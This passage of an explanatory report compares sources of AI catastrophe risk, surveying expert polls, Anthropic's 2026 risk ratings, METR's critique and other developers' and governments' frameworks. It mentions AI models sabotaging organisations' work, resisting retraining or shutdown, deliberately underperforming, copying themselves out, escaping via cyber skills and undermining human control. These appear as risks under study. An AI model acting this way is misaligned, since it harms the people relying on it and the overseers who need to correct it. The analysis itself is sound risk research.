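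Harm caused by a misaligned model could not occur without AI, so all of it counts under the first two baselines. Under the third, how much counts depends on whether another developer's model would have caused the same catastrophe. If five companies were about to make the same mistake, AI as a whole would still account for all of the harm, but each company could argue that its own decision made no difference.

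### Indirect effects

A model can also raise the risk from other sources without carrying out an attack itself. For example, it might distort safety research or leave a weakness in software that criminals later exploit. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a relative 50% or more, such as from 2% to 3%. It reasons that an increase of this size carries about half as much expected harm as the catastrophes themselves. If the catastrophes account for 100,000 expected deaths a year, the sabotage would add 50,000.

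The figure of 50,000 deaths applies only if the sabotage happens. If the chance of sabotage is one in ten, the expected addition is 5,000 deaths. An analyst also has to avoid counting these deaths twice, since a forecast of bioterrorism may already include attacks that succeed because a model secretly weakened a defence. Those deaths would appear in the statistics as deaths from misuse, even though better alignment might have prevented them.

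Automated research could have the widest indirect effects. In a policy proposal, Anthropic lists it as a catastrophic risk because it could accelerate or amplify the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company was already seeing signs of acceleration. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's August report, a year of progress would equal a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in a model's computing power. One danger, according to the report, is that an authoritarian government might build a lead that keeps growing. Mowshowitz objects that such rapid change could do unbounded harm even if no model had dangerous goals and nothing in particular went wrong.

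A developer can also speed up its rivals, who may copy its models' answers or learn from its methods. Its commercial success may attract more investment to the whole industry. Faster progress would leave less time to study moderately capable systems, improve safeguards and write laws. But Anthropic argues that faster progress might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, or bring advanced AI while computing hardware is still scarce enough to limit sudden jumps. It doesn't claim to know which effects are larger, and calls them a meaningful caveat to its low risk ratings. Outsiders have reason to be cautious about any developer's estimate of these effects, since a company that sells AI has an interest in concluding that faster progress is safe.

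### Protections that conflict

Restricting access to a model makes misuse by small actors harder, but it also gives those who keep access an advantage over everyone else. In February 2026 Anthropic let up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company use its models without the usual filters. Its product for US government users with security clearances didn't require them either. Such exemptions are reasonable for medicine and defence, and filters on biology questions have little to do with preventing coups. Keeping the best general-purpose models private could matter more. Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than the models it sold.

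In an invented example, an open release has 20 units of expected harm from misuse and 5 from a human takeover. Restricting access cuts the expected harm from misuse to 5 but raises the expected harm from takeover to 15. The restriction is still worthwhile, because the total falls from 25 to 20. But an analyst who looked only at misuse would think it had prevented 15 units of harm instead of 5.

Developers can reduce the conflict by restricting insiders as well. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers should limit and monitor what all employees, including the chief executive, can do with it. Giving rival companies, courts and independent auditors access to comparable models would also help, but each additional user would create another opportunity for theft or misuse.

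Obedience creates a harder conflict. A model that always does what its owner wants is easy to correct, but it would also help an owner who wanted to seize power. A model that refuses some of its owner's orders could prevent a coup, but if its values were slightly wrong, it might use the same independence to resist retraining.

One compromise is to let a model refuse to take part in serious wrongdoing but never let it deceive its owner, sabotage work or resist being changed or switched off. This would deny a plotter the model's help while keeping the model correctable. A plotter who controlled the training could try to remove the refusals, so the compromise also requires other people to oversee changes to the model. These overseers would have to be independent enough to say no to the company's head and be protected from dismissal for doing so.

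### The value of one more unit of work

More work on a smaller risk can do more good than more work on the largest one. The benefit is the expected harm multiplied by the share of it that the work would prevent. Suppose risk A is expected to cause a million deaths, and one more team could prevent 0.01% of them, or 100 deaths. Risk B is expected to cause 50,000 deaths, but one more team could prevent 1% of them, or 500 deaths. The next team should work on B, even though A is 20 times larger.

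The best place to put the next team changes as funding grows, because the easiest improvements usually come first. If each further team working on B saved half as many people as the one before, the second would save 250, the third 125 and the fourth about 63. If a team working on A would still save 100, the first three teams should go to B and the fourth to A. Two planners can therefore agree that AI takeover is the largest risk and still fund different work, if one thinks alignment research is making progress and the other thinks extra vaccine factories would save more people.

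When Anthropic chooses which threats to prioritise, it considers both expected harm and whether work on one threat would help with others. Better protection for model weights, for instance, can stop a foreign spy from stealing a model and make it harder for the model to copy itself out. Anthropic also puts more emphasis on prevention where there would be little early warning. A government may get no practice before an engineered pandemic, whereas a company may survive many small cyberattacks and learn from each.

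The baseline problem also applies to funders. If a government is certain to pay for a laboratory's work, a donor who gives the laboratory a million dollars shouldn't take credit for that work. The donation is worth only what the laboratory or the government does with the money it frees up. That money might fund excellent research on a neglected risk or minor improvements to a building.

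## What surveys of experts show

Most surveys of AI experts ask how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but don't ask who or what would cause it. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance about causes in August 2020. They told the researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. They wrote to 135 people, most of them at leading research organisations, and 75 replied.

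### Dividing a catastrophe by cause

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little that people value |
| Influence-seeking AI | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people die out or permanently lose all control over the future |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some control |
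| War | People fight a war that AI has made worse, and their deliberate acts cause a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI |
| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI, outside such a war |

The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. War and misuse therefore look about as likely as any one kind of misalignment. But the first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median for their combined probability was 50%, at least four times the median for misuse. This total can exceed the sum of the three separate medians because medians, unlike means, don't have to add up.

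Respondents also disagreed widely, which the similar medians don't show. Nearly two thirds gave three or more scenarios a probability of 10% or less, but every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter answered 5% or less and a quarter answered 20% or more. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

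Another problem was the definition of an AI catastrophe, which covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI system would have prevented if somebody had built one. The organisers had meant to include such cases but agreed that their instructions should have said so.

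These answers are now mostly of historical interest, because respondents gave them before chatbots were in wide use and years before AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Opinion was already changing, as 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. The answers also don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. A respondent who attributed 10% of the total risk to misuse would put the chance of a catastrophe from misuse at 0.5% if they thought the total risk was 5%, but at 5% if they thought the total was 50%.

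### Where safety leaders would add resources

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees before the event. They published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

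Attendees had different events in mind. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each type of risk, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 participants wanted more resources for it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. If everyone answered, eight people choosing "less" could produce that average, provided the other answers cancelled out.

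This slight lean came almost entirely from people who expected advanced AI later. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Attendees who thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misalignment, while those who gave a later date leaned substantially towards spending less. Perhaps people with later dates expect others to solve more of the problem in time. If attendees have since come to expect AGI sooner, a repeat of the survey could well show an average lean towards spending more, even if nobody has changed their mind about how hard alignment is.

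The scores measure opinions about further spending, not about which risk is larger. One respondent said their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. Another wanted less spent on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, whereas an authoritarian takeover might come from those agencies.

The question was also ambiguous. Some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one risk meant less for another. Others may have wanted the whole field to grow and chosen "more" for nearly everything. Attendees who assumed a fixed budget and wanted more work on human takeover would have had to cut something else, and they may have chosen misalignment if it already had the most funding.

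A critic who made this point also thought the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and had then given them a reading list that included memos by prominent people arguing for more work on human takeover. In his view, reporting the answers as what AI safety leaders believe would amplify opinions that were already influential. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

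One of the organisers accepted that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk, but thought the critic overstated the influence of the reading. Soon after launch, the organisers began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and memos arguing for more work on risks from aligned AI did well. Many attendees had probably thought about the questions before, and many had probably answered them before reading the memos. The organiser's reply is fairly persuasive about the memos, but less so about who was invited. Another critic listed five groups with distinct views, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

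### What other AI researchers worry about

In 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals to take a survey, and 2,778 took part. Half of those who answered put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 5% or more. The survey aimed to cover the wider field rather than just people who attend summits on existential risk, who have usually already decided that the risk is serious.

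Several researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear existential risk. For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include that question.

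Van Erven's complaint is especially relevant to ranking the sources of harm. Two respondents might both answer 5%, one thinking of an engineered plague and the other of a rogue AI system. They would appear to agree, but their answers would support spending on different things.

In mid-2024 a team at University College London asked researchers a much more open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the written answers into categories. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,260 researchers, whom the team found through their published papers.

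| Category of worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Geopolitics | 0.2% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and worry about how people use it. They criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and for hiding how varied and uncertain their views are.

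The two surveys are more compatible than their figures suggest. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already doing damage. The comparison also depends on how answers are grouped. Adding "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) to existential risk and alignment gives 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The true share may be lower, because one answer could be counted in as many as three categories. "Misuse" is also hard to interpret. The team defined it as incorrect or inappropriate use, but their example concerns a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds like malice.

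The worries also varied with expectations about AI. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment than those who did not (5% versus 1%), and less likely to worry about hype (2% versus 10%). People who expect weaker systems naturally worry about different harms. The answers are more than two years old, so attitudes may have changed.

### Why researchers disagree

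In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for beliefs that might explain these differences. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, and 111 responded. The respondents fell into two broad groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. The other saw AI as an agent that could become uncontrollable, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

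Of the experts surveyed, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, but a survey with only one of the questions would have counted these people on one side.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. For example, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This idea, that some things are useful for almost any aim, is central to Carlsmith's argument. People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The worry may also come before the familiarity, because people who are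 already worried are more likely to read about AI safety.

Field tested the effect of information more directly by giving each participant one of four short texts. Three warned of dangers from AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. None clearly changed participants' opinions. Reading a short text is a weak test, but the result gives little reason to think that explaining the arguments would end the disagreement.

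Whether an expert sees AI as a tool or an agent is also a poor guide to their opinion about misuse. Someone who thinks AI will always obey people might still be very worried about people using it to do harm. When Field asked about misconceptions, one respondent wrote that the most pressing risk came from corporations using AI unethically, not from an evil AI destroying humanity. A person who agrees that "catastrophic risks" are overstated could have misuse, misalignment or both in mind.

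### Experts against superforecasters

AI researchers know the technology, but they may not be good at estimating the probability of rare events. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 therefore brought together 89 experts on various threats and 80 superforecasters. They made forecasts, tried to persuade each other and revised their answers. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4%. Excluding the seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

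Later events have not shown whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and found both groups about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at about 2%, and the experts had put it at about 9%.

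It now looks less likely that superforecasters gave low estimates of risk because they expected slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters on its regular panel expected faster progress than experts did on at least one measure. The median forecast for when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts.

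In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics examine their disagreement together. The worried group were all experts, and the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The two groups were much closer when asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that period, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm might come and how extreme it would be, which is still a large disagreement for someone planning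 a five-year budget.

### Rating each risk separately

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closest to a current ranking in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, they surveyed 272 experts with the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, first if governments and companies added no new protections and then if they took practical, cost-effective measures.

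| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new protections | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks ranks above misalignment here, but only by about four percentage points. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks alone runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, so the order could easily differ in another sample. The top category, "dangerous capabilities", doesn't help separate the two because it includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and accidents.

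The percentages are much higher than in the tournament, partly because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, $100 billion of financial loss or a global collapse of democracy. Since cybercrime already costs an estimated $500 billion a year, an expert could predict a catastrophe from cyberattacks without expecting any deaths. A million deaths and a permanent worldwide dictatorship get the same score, although many people would consider the dictatorship far worse.

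Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 80 in power centralisation. The estimates therefore come from different, partly overlapping groups, and people may specialise in a risk because it worries them. When Saeri and colleagues let everyone choose up to three top concerns from the full list, the most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralisation (23.5%). This result supports the high ranking of human misuse, although it measures how many people are concerned rather than how much harm they expect.

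The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation, because the risks are probably correlated and the experts didn't estimate a combined probability. The categories also overlap, so one AI-assisted pandemic could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

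### Who answered and what they were asked

| Respondents | Question | Did it separate the sources of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| 75 safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Cause of an AI catastrophe, supposing one happens | Yes, into misalignment, war, misuse and other |
| 169 experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | No |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | Mostly no |
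| 4,260 AI researchers, 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | Single greatest worry | Partly, when the team sorted the answers |
| 111 machine-learning and safety experts (Field) | Agreement with statements about AI | No |
| 272 AI risk experts, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Chance of catastrophe within five years | Yes, though categories overlap |
| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Chance of extinction or disempowerment by 2100, and where to spend more | Only for spending |

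Even a large survey can mislead if worried people are more likely to reply. Suppose that 2,000 of 20,000 researchers are very worried about extinction, and that 30% of them answer a survey, compared with 12% of the others. The survey gets 2,760 replies, about as many as AI Impacts received, and 22% of them come from very worried people, more than twice the true share of 10%. Sending more invitations wouldn't correct this. The bias could also go the other way if people who fear catastrophe are tired of giving probabilities or sceptics are keen to object.

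Some respondents may also report lower probabilities than they believe. One researcher recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in the August 2020 survey because they feared making the field look strange. The researcher had noticed giving lower figures than usual when talking to people who seemed likely to be put off by high ones.

Small changes in a question's wording can affect survey results as much as the choice of respondents. AI Impacts asked some people about extinction or disempowerment from any advance in AI, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The added detail seems to have raised people's estimates, as it can in a long argument like Carlsmith's. A survey that lists three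 kinds of misalignment and one kind of misuse could therefore raise the total estimate for misalignment just by describing it more fully.

In May 2021 a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two similar-sounding questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The median estimates were a 20% chance that the future would be drastically worse because humanity did too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance that it would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. One person answered 20% to the first and 90% to the second, explaining that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Quoting only one of those numbers as this person's estimate of "the risk from misalignment" would be misleading.

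Organisers can also misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents its regular panel, at first described some answers as the probabilities of different speeds of AI progress, but the panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each description. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25% for "rapid". The institute corrected the report after a reader pointed out the error.

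The panel's ninth round, in 2026, asked about several outcomes separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, either from any cause or directly from AI. Other questions covered smaller AI disasters, losses from cybercrime and the decline of democracy in large economies. Comparing the answers about the two kinds of catastrophe helps to show how much of the total risk people attribute to AI, but "directly" could exclude a war that AI had made more likely.

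None of these surveys separates misuse by small actors from misuse by states. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett put every actor into one scenario unless the misuse happened in a war, and Saeri and colleagues put lone attackers and national weapons programmes into one category. To compare all three sources of risk, researchers would need to ask the same people about small actors, states and misaligned models, using the same threshold of harm and deadline for each.

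## How developers and governments set priorities

Developers and governments have to divide their effort among threats even though experts disagree. Several publish lists of the harms they prioritize. Anthropic goes further by explaining why it chose each threat and rating how large the risk currently is.

### How Anthropic chooses threats

In February 2026 Anthropic said it prioritizes threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging. It sometimes makes rough estimates of expected harm and sometimes reasons informally about which threats would rank highest. AI must also clearly add to the risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions contribute. Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or done little damage, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change that pattern. It gives extra weight to threats that would come with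 few warning signs and to those where work on them would also help with other threats.

The list contains four threats. The first is individuals or small groups making known chemical or biological weapons, and the second is better-resourced teams creating novel ones. The third is sabotage by AI models inside organisations that rely on them, which Anthropic now calls misalignment in high-stakes settings. The fourth is automated research and development.

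The historical check rules out fewer threats than it seems to. Of the four threats, only known weapons have much of a historical record, and small groups have mostly failed with them. The others are on the list because Anthropic expects AI to change the pattern. Anthropic may well be right, but this means the list is based mostly on its argument about AI rather than on history. Cyberattacks are not on the list, although they have a long and expensive record.

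Some of the choices seem to have depended more on severity than on likelihood. Anthropic made biological weapons a major initial focus of its testing because of the potential consequences. It considers a catastrophe from a novel weapon highly unlikely, but thinks the damage could exceed that of any threat not on its list. It also hopes work on sabotage will give it early practice with problems it expects to face in a worse form later.

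### The ratings for February and August

Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026 rate each threat in words.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | February's rating corrected to low |
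| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, apparently unchanged |

Three of the four ratings rose in August, although the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts only two increases, for misalignment and known weapons. It describes automated research as staying at "low", but February's table rated it "very low", and a news story carried by the trading platform Webull confirms that it was "low" in August. The known weapons rating was corrected after the discovery that filters had been off on contractor platforms.

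In April, before the July incidents, Anthropic assessed the misalignment risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models.

In February, Anthropic rated novel weapons as the highest risk. By August, it rated all four threats "low", so the ratings no longer ranked them. One threat could still be ten times as large as another, because Anthropic doesn't attach numbers to its ratings.

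A rating is also a poor guide to where effort should go next, because it describes current models. Automated research had the lowest rating of the four threats in February, and the rating was very low only because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do the research. But in the same report, Anthropic wrote that the value at stake "could be a multiple" of that in any of the others, and that its best guess was that automated research was the threat most likely to transform the world. Anthropic raised the rating six months later. Mowshowitz thinks the reports should also estimate the risk from future models.

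### Why automated research is both a human and an AI risk

Anthropic expects that within a few years AI could do most or all of the work of advancing some fields, such as energy, robotics, cyberwarfare and AI itself. It describes three dangers. An authoritarian government might gain a growing lead in AI and use it to get ahead in weapons and surveillance. If the models doing the research had dangerous goals, they could use the new technology to take control from people. And if AI sped up AI research, a very broad set of risks could arrive sooner, including some not on the list.

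The same ability is therefore dangerous whether a government, a company or the model itself decides how to use it. As with other threats, the danger from a government or company is called misuse if someone intends the harm, and structural risk if rivals are only trying to keep up. The danger from the model's own decisions is called misalignment.

The protections that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry reflect this overlap. Anthropic says a developer whose AI can automate the work of top research teams should be able to show that using or stealing the model would not make any user, even one backed by a leading state, or any malicious employee with the highest level of access much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that its models have no dangerous goals, or are unlikely for some other reason to cause a catastrophe by themselves. A budget that separated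 human threats from AI threats would have to divide this work between them more or less arbitrarily.

Under Anthropic's policy, its models can cross the threshold in two ways. They cross it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. They also cross it if AI progress reaches double the rate expected without significant help from AI, automation plausibly caused much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

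Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple their computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which together equal a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold increase. Making researchers twice as productive might fall well short of this, because experiments still take time and computing power.

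According to Webull, Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. The company was less sure of this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2, in use at the same time, scored 62.8% on one measure of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers.

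### METR's criticism

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on an internal set of AI research tasks. Anthropic would have ruled out that the model matched an entry-level researcher if it had scored below 0.6. The company instead relied mainly on a survey, in which it asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months and with better supporting software. Anthropic reported that no participant thought this more likely than not.

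METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey therefore couldn't support a rating of "very low", because the result would have been the same whether all 16 people privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

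The result was also less unanimous than it looked. Five of the 16 first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them for clarification. Four then ended up below 50%, and the fifth never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that the company had pressed anyone hard, but it pointed out that following up only the more worrying answers could bias the result. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's title and introduction that the purpose was to help rule a risk in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR was already sceptical, based on its own earlier trials, that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

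A more basic problem was that the argument ruled out only full automation. METR imagined AI systems that write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. Research could then speed up enormously without any model fully replacing a researcher. METR also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would become dangerous to automate before other fields, such as biology or cybersecurity, though it thought the assumption was probably correct.

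METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%, along with measurements such as how fast algorithms were becoming more efficient.

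This matters for any ranking that uses the February ratings. Months of public use can't inform the decision to release a model, and the next model may be capable enough that the missing evidence would have changed that decision.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets five criteria for the risks OpenAI tracks most closely. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a far higher threshold than California's.

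A harm is net new if nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of about 2021 and no advanced AI. The comparison includes scale, cost and who causes the harm, so a plague that a state laboratory could already make can still count if AI would let a novice make one. But the criterion is poorly suited to dangers that AI makes only somewhat more likely, such as a nuclear war between states that already have the weapons.

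Three categories met the criteria in that version: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The "high" threshold for weapons concerns people with a basic technical background who make known agents. The "critical" threshold includes experts who develop highly dangerous new ones. For cyberattacks and self-improvement, the thresholds describe what the model can do rather than who uses it. No threshold is specific to states, although a state might use a model that crosses one.

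OpenAI asks for safeguards against both malicious users and a misaligned model once a model has a sufficiently dangerous ability. Misalignment itself isn't one of the three tracked categories. OpenAI studies warning signs such as deliberate underperformance, self-copying and attempts to undermine safeguards, although it has not set similar thresholds for them. Tying safeguards to ability makes sense if a weak model with bad aims can do little damage, but it works less well if a model can hide how capable it is.

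Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Its weapons threshold refers to actors with low to medium resources, while its cyber threshold is based on the additional harm attacks could do, whoever carries them out. Its misalignment criteria concern models with enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control. The framework also applies misalignment protections to models that can greatly accelerate AI research.

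OpenAI took persuasion off its main list in April 2025 and left it to other policies, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list five months later. Both had much the same public evidence, so they probably disagreed about whether persuasion can do sudden, severe damage or belongs under the everyday rules for product use.

### Should cyberattack be on the list?

Anthropic is the only one of the three that leaves cyberattack out of its core threats. One argument for this is that most attacks cause financial losses rather than deaths, and victims usually recover. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic contrasts this with biology, where it struggles to see how AI-assisted countermeasures could outweigh the risks. Frequent small cyberattacks also serve as warnings.

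Those who want to prioritize cyberattacks can point to the break-ins of July 2026 and to power grids and hospitals, where an attack could kill people. Cyber skills also add to the threats that are on Anthropic's list, because a state could use them to steal a model's weights and a misaligned model could use them to escape. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice.

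OpenAI includes cyberattack among the risks it prioritizes, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was slowing the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities.

Anthropic also acts against harms outside its core list. Its threat intelligence report (Anthropic, 2026) covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the copying of its models' abilities. The omission therefore affects whether Anthropic has to argue publicly, every few months, that the remaining risk is acceptable more than it affects whether the company stops hackers.

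The omission is easy to defend if only disasters on the scale of a pandemic count as catastrophic, but hard to defend under California's billion-dollar threshold.

### Lists from public bodies

The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is law. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code mentions concentration of power as one to consider.

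The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence for governments and doesn't tell developers what to do. It groups eight risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but doesn't rank them. They range from biological weapons and loss of control to effects on jobs and human autonomy. The report and the EU code define loss of control differently, with different ranges of outcomes and expectations about timing, so two officials who both call it a priority may be worried about different events.

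American state laws, such as California's, have narrower lists. The table compares these lists with the developers' own, using the versions described above.

| Harm | Anthropic's core list | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code | International report | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only without meaningful supervision |
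| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes | Through safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a source of other risks | Not separately | No |
| Manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seizure of power by a developer or government | In part | No | No | As a risk to consider | Not separately | No |

Biological and chemical weapons are the only harm that every list includes without qualification. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists aren't independent. The same experts advise several of the bodies that wrote them, and companies and governments read each other's work.

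China's recent statements are less specific but express striking concern. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the ifeng news article *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. In the same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay suggests that concern about misalignment is no longer confined to Western laboratories, but it isn't a regulation and doesn't show how China would divide its effort among AI risks.

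### What the lists leave out

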